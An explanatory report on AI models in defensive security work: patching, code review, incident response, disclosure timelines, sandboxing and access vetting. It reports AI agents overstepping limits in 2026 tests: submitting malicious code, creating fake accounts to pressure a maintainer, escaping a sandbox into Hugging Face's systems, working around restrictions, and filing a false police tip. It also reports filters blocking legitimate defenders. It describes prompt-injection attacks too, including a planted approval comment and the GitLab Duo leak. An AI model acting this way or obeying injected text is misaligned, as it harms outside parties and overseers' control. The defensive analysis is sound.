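# Frontier AI models in defensive security work: drafting patches, checking code before release, responding to attacks and moving legacy code to memory-safe languages

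## The four tasks and the terms they use

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Attackers can use them to break into computer systems, and companies, open-source projects and governments use them to keep attackers out. Much of this defensive work concerns vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owners do not allow, such as reveal private data or run the attacker's commands. The defensive work divides into four tasks.

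In patching, a model receives source code and evidence of a vulnerability and returns a patch, which is a change to the code meant to remove the flaw. A bad patch leaves the flaw in place, but people stop worrying about it. In release checking, a model reads new code before its developers ship it and returns a list of suspected problems. False alarms waste reviewers' time, and missed flaws reach every user. In threat response, a model receives alerts, logs and suspicious files from running systems and returns an account of what happened, sometimes with an action against the attacker. A wrong action can halt a healthy business. In translation, a model rewrites an old C or C++ program in a newer language such as Rust, and the new program should do the same job. A bad translation changes the program's behaviour without anyone noticing.

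Some of these mistakes are noticed much sooner than others. When software wrongly cuts a payment server off the network, someone reports it within minutes. A patch that leaves the flaw open, or a translation that rounds a number differently, can go unnoticed for years, so patching and translation depend heavily on the tests people run beforehand.

### A buffer overrun in C

The following C program has a small flaw that illustrates most of the terms. In C, the programmer is responsible for keeping every write inside the memory reserved for it, and this program writes outside that memory.

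```c
#include <stdio.h>
#include <string.h>

void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];              /* room for 16 bytes */
    strcpy(buf, name);         /* copies all of name, however long */
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}

int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    if (argc > 1) greet(argv[1]);
    return 0;
}
```

C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so the buffer `buf` has room for 15 letters and that byte. The program prints a greeting for the name Ada, but if the name has 40 letters, `strcpy` writes 41 bytes, and the last 25 overwrite the memory after the buffer. That memory may hold other variables, or the address where the processor continues after `greet` finishes. Whoever chooses the name also chooses those 25 bytes, and so may be able to control what the program does next.

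Flaws this plain still turn up in real software. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, has a public disclosure dashboard that lists a flaw its models found in OpenSC, a set of open-source tools for smart cards. The code copied data of any length into a 32-byte buffer. Of the roughly 95 numbered vulnerability records public on the dashboard in early November 2026, nearly half concern writes outside a buffer, and about two thirds concern memory errors of some kind. The list leans towards projects in C and C++, so the share of memory errors would be lower for software at large. It also includes flaws unrelated to memory, such as a login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat.

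The 40-letter name is a proof-of-concept input, meaning one that triggers a flaw and so shows that the flaw is real. It has to reach the faulty code through the program's normal input. If `main` rejected long names before calling `greet`, the faulty line would still be there, but no attacker could reach it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other infrastructure software, complains of AI-written reports in which the model copies part of a project's code into a separate file and attacks the copy, which proves nothing about the application.

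A memory error does not always crash a program, because one or two stray bytes may fall into unused space. Developers therefore build test versions with a sanitizer, instrumentation added by the compiler that stops a program and reports when it misuses memory. AddressSanitizer, the common one for this kind of error, puts forbidden zones around each buffer. Given the 40-letter name, it would halt the program at `strcpy` and print the line number. Sanitizers work well with fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer that tried names of random length on `greet` would trigger the flaw almost at once.

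A reasonable patch checks the length before the copy:

```c
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof buf) {
        fprintf(stderr, "name too long\n");
        return;
    }
```

If the patch used `>` instead of `>=`, the program would reject the 40-letter proof-of-concept name and the sanitizer would report no error. But the vulnerability would remain, because with a name of exactly 16 letters the program would still write the final zero byte past the end of the buffer. A patch can also be too strict: a limit of ten letters would fix the vulnerability but reject longer names that used to fit. A regression test, which checks that existing behaviour still works after a change, would catch this mistake if it included a 15-letter name.

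A semantically correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and preserves the program's intended behaviour. The code does not show whether a long name should lead to an error message, a shortened greeting or a bigger buffer, so a model that reads only the code has to guess which was intended.

### What safe Rust would change

Rust is a memory-safe language, one that rules out whole classes of memory error. A fairly literal translation of `greet` looks like this:

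```rust
fn greet(name: &[u8]) {
    let mut buf = [0u8; 16];
    buf[..name.len()].copy_from_slice(name);
    println!("Hello, {}", String::from_utf8_lossy(&buf[..name.len()]));
}
```

Rust stores the length of `name` with it, and the program compares that length with the size of the buffer before copying. A 40-letter name needs 40 bytes and the array holds only 16, so the program stops with an error before it writes anything. An attacker could still shut down a server that halts this way by sending it a long name, but can no longer decide what ends up in memory.

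The compiler's memory-safety guarantees do not fully apply to unsafe Rust, which is Rust code in specially marked blocks. Programmers need these blocks to call C libraries, for example. Anthropic lists a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, in a Rust source file of Suricata, a network-monitoring tool that mixes C and Rust. Safe Rust prevents that error, so unsafe Rust or the tool's C code probably contributed to it.

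The Rust translation above also changes the program's behavior in a way that is easy to overlook. The C program prints the bytes of a name unchanged, but the Rust version replaces any byte that is not valid in UTF-8, the modern standard for encoding text. The name José, typed on an old system with a different encoding, therefore loses its last letter, while every test with the name Ada still passes. Differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares all their output, would expose the difference if the inputs included a name like José in the old encoding. A fair test also needs held-out inputs, which the system that produced the code never saw, because a model can fit its code to the examples it has.

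### Agents and scaffolds

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To repair `greet`, it has to work as an agent, calling tools such as a compiler or a search in a loop until the task is done. The agent might read the file, build the program with a sanitizer, run it on the 40-letter name, read the error report, edit the line, then build and run the program again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, limits and feedback. Companies often call it a "harness". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that helps Claude map a codebase, start further agents to scan it, sort the findings and write reports. The scaffold also determines whether a model can only suggest a change or can install it on a live system.

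Precision and recall measure how well an agent finds flaws. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that are reported. If a program has ten flaws and an agent reports twenty problems, five of them real, precision is 25% and recall is 50%. Outside a prepared test, nobody knows the recall because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real code, and companies tend to publish something closer to precision. The "true positive rate" in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) is the share of findings reviewed by outside security firms that those firms confirmed as real. It counts duplicates and flaws that the project will not fix as true positives, so the people who receive the reports can still waste a good deal of work when the rate is high.

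A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An agent in a SOC searches logs, whereas a patching agent runs a compiler. Some scaffolds also let the SOC agent carry out containment, which means limiting an attack by, for example, cutting a computer off the network or disabling an account. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that the US Army wants Project Griffin's agents to read the feeds from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. In the same article, an Army official worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries another target.

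Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent's model treats the text as an instruction. Defensive agents are exposed to it because they read code, emails and log entries that strangers wrote. For example, an attacker might add a comment to a submitted file saying that a senior reviewer has already approved the change and that no further check is necessary.

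### From discovery to an installed fix

A maintainer decides which changes enter an open-source project, often as a volunteer. An outsider who finds a vulnerability customarily tells the maintainer privately (or the vendor, if the software is commercial) and keeps the details from the public until a fix exists or a deadline passes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises finders to send a proof of concept, a proposed patch and tests with the report. Finders keep the details private because an attacker could use the proof of concept just as well.

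The maintainer then reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, writes or adapts a fix and releases a new version. An advisory tells users which versions have the flaw and where to get the fix. It usually carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a shared identifier for the flaw. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory. Users are safe only once they install the new version. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". The gap is dangerous because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and language models have made that comparison very fast.

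The customary deadline for disclosure is 90 days. If a patch arrives sooner, finders usually wait about 45 more days before publishing, to give users time to update. In November 2026 two prominent finders decided that this was too long. Silvanovich's team, Google's Project Zero, used to add 30 days to the 90 for users to install a fix. It has dropped the extra time and will publish 90 days after a report, whether or not a fix exists. That deadline will fall to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress,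 and sets a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Both organisations argue mainly that a long silence made sense while a second discovery of the same flaw was unlikely, but that one is now likely because many people run similar models over the same code. Neither organisation estimates how often this happens. The two disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that it should not affect the deadline, since a serious flaw is no easier for an attacker to find than a trivial one. Anthropic's shorter window for serious flaws makes sense if the deadline should reflect the damage an attacker could do with the flaw. The vendors Project Zero consulted warned that too sudden a change would expose users to unfixed flaws, would push reports with a deadline ahead of worse problems without one, and might lead some companies to give up on the deadline altogether. Project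 Zero chose to shorten the window in stages because of those objections.

### Cheap discovery, slow repair

Defensive uses of AI grew in 2026 because models had made flaws easy to find, and verifying and repairing them became the slow step. Scores on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Silvanovich's team finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. CNCF warns that people with no expertise can now easily find real flaws, and can just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs between one and eight hours to evaluate each report. A genuine flaw then needs a fix, a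 release and an upgrade by every user. Anthropic and OpenAI both call the work that follows discovery the new bottleneck. Both sell tools for it, but CNCF, which represents the people facing the backlog, describes projects that are already stuck sorting reports.

The two companies run the large programmes in the field. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. It added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and had scanned more than 1,000 by May. It pays outside firms to check many of the findings before maintainers see them. Since October, maintainers have been able to sign up for periodic scans through OSS Scanner, a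 free service. Most of this work concerns flaws in code, though one partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports criticism from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, that the programme produces many findings but few repairs and shifts the checking onto maintainers.

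OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 to find vulnerabilities, generate patches and validate fixes inside companies' code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists models, including a variant for security specialists, and a product called Codex Security. Codex Security looks for flaws, works out whether an attacker could reach them, then drafts and tests a patch, while people decide which changes to apply. Daybreak also includes a partner scheme, through which security vendors build the models into their own products, and Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits. Patch the Planet pays researchers to work alongside open-source maintainers and weed out false and duplicate reports before maintainers have to read them. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*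 (2026), announced in September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. Like Anthropic, OpenAI vets the users of its most capable security models.

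## Limits on what the model can reach and who may use it

An agent that looks for flaws or investigates an attack has to run commands, read private code and open malicious files. If the model makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, this access can harm the organisation that runs the agent, so the organisation restricts what the agent can reach. The model's supplier also sets rules about who may use the model and for what, and these have caused far more argument than the organisation's own restrictions.

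### Containing the agent

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, released a free guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI in October 2026. When introducing it, OpenSSF (2026) told developers to run the AI in a sandbox (an isolated environment), require a person's approval for risky actions and include a kill switch. Czarniak (2026), writing for Google Cloud's security consultancy Mandiant, gives companies a more detailed list of precautions in *Demystifying AI Exploits*. Google sells some of the products the article recommends, but most of the advice applies to any supplier.

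Suppose a company uses an agent to repair the `greet` program from the previous section. The agent needs a copy of the source code, a compiler and somewhere to run the result. It doesn't need the customer database, staff email or the keys that sign new releases, so the company should block its access to them.

The usual way to limit what a model can reach is to run it in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the computer, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Containers start faster, but they all share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Czarniak recommends isolated containers without administrator rights, so that a destructive command damages only the container. Isolation matters more for security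 agents than for most software, because they deliberately run proof-of-concept inputs and build code written by strangers. Czarniak also wants companies to test agents on made-up data, away from live systems, so that an agent that makes a mistake can't reach real customer records.

Cutting an agent off from the internet stops it from sending the company's secrets to strangers and protects outsiders from the agent. It is also inconvenient, because many programs download other people's packages while they build, so a company may have to allow some connections and block the rest. Czarniak recommends fetching these packages through one central store that checks them first, and watching where the agent's data goes while it runs, but acknowledges that tracing data through a language model is still hard. One connection usually stays open anyway, because the model runs on its developer's servers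 and everything the agent reads is sent there. Czarniak advises companies to insist on contracts that bar the provider from keeping any of it. Aniszczyk and colleagues instead suggest running an open model on local hardware, which keeps sensitive data inside the company but gives up some of the ability of the largest models.

To propose a change, an agent also needs a credential, such as a token that lets it write to the project's repository. Czarniak recommends a token that expires quickly and works only for the repository and branch under review. Someone who hijacks the agent then cannot use it to alter the company's other software, and a stolen token soon becomes useless. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a responsible person. If it uses an employee's account, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee made a change.

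Logs of the agent's inputs, actions, stated reasoning and output let people reconstruct what it did. They should sit outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit them.

Human approval is the most burdensome of these limits. When OpenSSF (2026) presented the guide again in November, it also reported a survey in which 58% of teams shipped code faster than security reviews could keep up. People who have to approve every command soon start doing so without thinking. It makes more sense to let the agent work freely inside the sandbox and to ask a person when something is about to leave it, such as a patch, a message or a report to a maintainer. A restart can fix a mistake inside the sandbox, but nobody can reliably take back a public message. Actions on live systems need stricter rules, which are discussed below under attack response.

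Many agents reach other services through third-party plug-ins, which can undo these limits without anyone noticing. Czarniak warns that an automatic update can turn a harmless plug-in malicious. Companies should therefore vet plug-ins like any other outside code. Before deploying an agent, they should also have people attack the whole agent in a test.

### Hostile text in the agent's reading

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to give its owner's instructions more weight, but no fixed boundary stops it from following an instruction in a file.

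Anyone can put text in front of a defensive agent by filing a bug report or opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. An attacker can also write into a web server's log by visiting the site, because the server records part of what each visitor sends. Czarniak adds source comments and third-party packages to the list, and advises companies to treat even their own codebase as untrusted. Attackers might use hidden text to instruct the agent to ignore a vulnerability, or to send out the passwords and settings of the machine it runs on.

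In May 2025, the security firm Legit Security documented a case of the second kind in GitLab Duo, an assistant that reviews proposed code changes and answers questions about them. The firm's researchers hid instructions in ordinary project material, including comments and descriptions of proposed changes. When someone with access to private code asked Duo about the project, Duo followed the hidden instructions and could leak that code. GitLab closed this route by changing how Duo displayed its answers.

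That repair left the model as vulnerable to prompt injection as before but removed the route for sending data out. The same reasoning supports network limits in general. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads hostile text, has access to private data and can send that data out. A code-scanning agent can hardly avoid reading hostile text and private data, but its owner can often block it from sending data out.

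Blocking the agent's ways of sending data out does not help when an attacker plants a comment in the code only to make the agent call bad code safe, because the agent gives that answer to its own user. OpenSSF recommends running a model several times because single runs miss things, but every run reads the same planted comment. A second check by a separate agent helps only if the comment does not mislead that agent too. Czarniak recommends filters that screen text before it reaches the agent. Some use fixed rules and others use models, which can themselves be fooled. Conventional scanners are a useful backstop because they follow fixed rules, so persuasive text does not change their findings. Many do let special comments switch off warnings for a line, so reviewers should check any such comment that a change adds. Czarniak recommends keeping the scanners running alongside the agents for other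 reasons as well.

### Incidents in 2026

Several agents did harm or came close to it in 2026 without being prompted by hostile text, mostly while their developers or a government institute were testing them. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for which it gave the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

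When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, asked separately, often described such an attack as harmful. An operator therefore cannot rely on a warning in the instructions in place of a network filter. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, which may partly explain why they attacked less.

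A second case that month began in a test environment at OpenAI. Aspen Digital's policy paper *Beyond Model Restrictions* recounts that an agent escaped while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agent spent several days on the internet, including about two and a half inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had named OpenAI, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with public models. It closed the flaw that had let the agent in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its controls on what may run in its clusters. Because the agent had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches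 a person within minutes on any day.

The OpenAI case is relevant to how far to trust a sandbox. A sandbox is software, so a model chosen for its skill at finding flaws may find one in the sandbox. This is a good reason to combine isolation with close monitoring and credentials that grant little access, which still help after an escape.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact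 minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One of the October cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the problem is not limited to the strongest models. Haiku submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody was hurt. But logs are of limited use unless people review them promptly, and Anthropic detected and reported the tip only after two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

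Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's own investigation, described in a November article in Futurism, found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Because the thieves combined the tool with older methods, the case is weak evidence of how much damage a hijacked agent can do alone. It does show that attackers will target a company's agents for the access they provide, as they already target administrators' accounts.

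These cases don't show how often such failures happen. Most come from tests designed to provoke attacks, often with the developers' safeguards removed, and an agent that only repairs code has fewer opportunities to fail in this way. Still, the limits in the published guidance closely match what went wrong. Live internet access contributed to the failures in the tests, and stolen credentials helped the intruder spread at Hugging Face.

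### Vetting the users

Developers of the strongest models also run filters that refuse requests or cut off answers that look like help with an attack. These filters sometimes block defenders, whose requests can look identical to an attacker's. For example, an incident responder and a thief with a stolen tool might both paste in a malicious script and ask what it does. The text alone doesn't distinguish them, so the companies have begun checking who is asking.

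Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the filters for people and organisations that pass such a check. Ordinary defensive work does not require the programme, since the generally available models will review code, patch known flaws and sort alerts. Until 6 October 2026 the programme had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then replaced this with three tiers and added Mythos, its most capable line. In the table, a penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission.

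| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
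| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. An individual open-source maintainer can obtain Defense Access with a passport or similar document and a description of the work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a numbered vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

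Anthropic also makes applicants adopt some of the limits that OpenSSF and Google recommend. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks on staff and controls on outgoing network traffic. The rules are strict because a stolen account with loosened filters would be valuable to an attacker.

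The programme's data rules, however, conflict with Google's advice, in which Czarniak tells companies to demand that providers keep none of their code or findings. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. A company with secret code therefore has to choose between letting the provider monitor for misuse and leaving no copy of its data behind. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which might ease the conflict.

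Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs a second approval, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model directly cannot yet get approval. These rules constrain small businesses, which tend to buy their security from such firms.

OpenAI has a comparable scheme within Daybreak called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to SC Media. It too depends on OpenAI's judgement of who is a defender.

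### Defenders on the wrong side of a filter

While responding to its July intrusion, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. The agents reconstructed the timeline and listed the affected credentials in hours rather than the days the company would have expected.

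Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. The reasoning is sound, though Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the advice because its main business is hosting such models. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

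Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs quoted by SC Media, had the same problem and still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the filters on newer models blocked more legitimate analysis. There are no public figures here on how often this happens to defenders. Anthropic's new tiers should help with the kind of work Hugging Face was doing, which is explicitly listed under Defense Access. But even a two-day review is too slow once an intruder is inside, so defenders have to apply in advance. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked sometimes while it refines the filters.

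### The case for restriction and the case against

If a new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, restricting it at first to the people who maintain important software gives them time to repair some of those flaws before attackers have anything similar. The developer of a hosted model can also notice abuse and close the account responsible, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

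The further open models lag behind the frontier, the longer restricting access to frontier models can delay attackers. The UK AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Aspen Digital. Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the newest frontier models in a joint British and American evaluation. Aspen Digital concludes that restrictions may become increasingly ineffective because attackers will use open models, whose use nobody monitors.

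A lead of a few months can still be useful if defenders spend it on repairs. Aspen Digital puts the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities at 43 days, and a four-month lead is nearly three times that. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of restricting access, because flaws on that list get urgent attention and others probably wait longer. The 43 days also exclude the time needed to find the flaw and write a fix.

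The stronger objection, to my mind, concerns who gets left out.

Hospitals, water companies and volunteer projects rarely have the staff to apply for special programmes or run their own model. Aspen Digital wants the US government to provide such operators with models and scaffolds. It says they would also need training and help with checking results, because a list of suspected flaws is useless to someone who cannot judge it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* addressed part of this need by announcing $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

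Relying on others for access to a model is also a risk. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks later. A defender abroad who had built a process around either model could do nothing about the restrictions except switch to another model.

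### AISLE's test of small models

The argument for restriction also depends on the restricted model being able to do something that the available ones cannot. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, challenged that premise in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model's abilities, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single request and no tools.

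All eight models found a buffer overrun in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). Results varied widely on a subtler OpenBSD flaw that depends on how very large numbers wrap around. One open model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third labeled the code robust. The rankings changed from task to task, and Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model.

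The obvious objection to Fort's test is that isolating the code removes most of the search. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty function among the vast number in an operating system, while Fort's models were given that function on its own, with a hint that one of the values came from the network. Fort acknowledges that the test did not measure search across a whole codebase, but replies that a good scaffold can narrow the search and that cheap models can be run on all the code.

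Checking every function works only if the models rarely report flaws in sound code. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired version. Only one model was right every time. At that overall false-alarm rate of two in three, a model checking 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, would report about 666 false alarms along with the real flaw. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a repaired function closely resembles a faulty one and the prompt may have nudged the models towards finding something. Even so, having to sort real flaws from false alarms brings back much of the difficulty that Fort's first test removed.

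AISLE's record on real software is better evidence for Fort's view. Fort says AISLE has found more than 180 vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, all confirmed by outside parties. In a comment on *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an essay on the dispute, Fort adds that AISLE found six confirmed flaws in the download tool curl after Mythos had scanned it and found one. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record is stronger evidence for the value of good scaffolds than for the value of small open models. The curl comparison also doesn't account for the money and expert time each side spent.

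Other evidence suggests Mythos Preview did make a difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overhyped* counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Better scaffolds, rival models and enthusiasm for searching may explain some of that rise. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

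The two sides disagree more about defence than about attack. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims to match Mythos at finding unknown flaws but makes no such claim about writing exploits, where the April article had already said Anthropic's model probably leads. If this is right, restrictions on exploit writing deny attackers a capability they cannot easily get elsewhere, while restrictions on finding and repairing flaws mostly inconvenience defenders. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this distinction, with a two-day check for defensive work and a much longer one for building attacks.

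## Drafting a patch: from a reproduced flaw to a candidate fix

Patching suits automation better than most security work. An agent can build a copy of a program in a container, crash it, delete the container and start again from the same state, so a bad attempt uses a little computing time and harms nobody. Memory errors also give a clear signal, because with a sanitizer in place, the program stops on the proof-of-concept input before a successful repair and keeps running after it. Software can repeat this check hundreds of times without human involvement.

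The published systems follow much the same procedure. An agent reproduces the flaw, traces it to its cause, edits the source code, compiles the program, runs the regression tests and replays the proof-of-concept input. If something fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. A patch that passes every check goes to a person.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial of this procedure was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that ended in August 2025. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final, where their systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in C and Java programs without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had competed, give the most detailed account in *SoK*, based on the contest's database and the teams' code. The organisers planted most of the flaws in real open-source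 programs, modelling them on old vulnerabilities but writing them afresh so that they could not be in the models' training data.

According to the official results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of the total. The 43 includes every flaw patched by at least one of the seven teams. Some early accounts use a total of 70, which DARPA later corrected. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these just after the final, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patches.

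DARPA also put the average cost per task at about $152. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives this as the cost of one successful result of any kind, including a crashing input or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models. That is more than $8,000 for each planted flaw they patched, although the money also paid for finding the flaws.

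The ranking is a poor guide to patching skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Another team scored badly on patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Zhang and colleagues also gave two fairly simple agents the 63 flaws and the crashing inputs, and each agent correctly patched about half. They conclude that a system reliably applying such basic methods would have finished in the top three.

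All seven teams released their code, but half a year later outsiders could hardly use it. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), several of whom belong to Team Atlanta, describe an open framework that runs such systems on a single machine. The framework keeps each system on its own network and sends every model request through a proxy, which blocks further requests once the system has spent its budget. Without a cap, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

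To test the framework, Chin and colleagues ran the flaw-finding parts of Atlantis on eight open-source projects, with 24 hours and $50 of model use for each. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, and reviewed every generated patch by hand before sending it. By publication in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet replied about the other six. OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS in May as a "sandbox" project, its label for early-stage work. Atlantis was still the only contest system they had moved to the framework.

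### Reproducing the flaw

An agent needs a build in which the flaw behaves as it does in the real project. Many systems get their builds from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, which can build more than 1,000 projects. Each project comes with instructions for making a container, a script that compiles the code with a sanitizer, and at least one harness, which is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. If a project has no harness, someone has to write one before the project can use OSS-CRS.

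Companies have to prepare something similar for their own software. In a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026), Eugene Yan of Anthropic recommends starting every agent from the same baseline container. This makes it easier to spot when a flaw exists only in an old version of a library that the company no longer runs.

Small mismatches in test setup caused failures in AIxCC. One planted flaw crashed the program only when the same input ran a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some teams' systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof of the flaw. An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d needed a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it.

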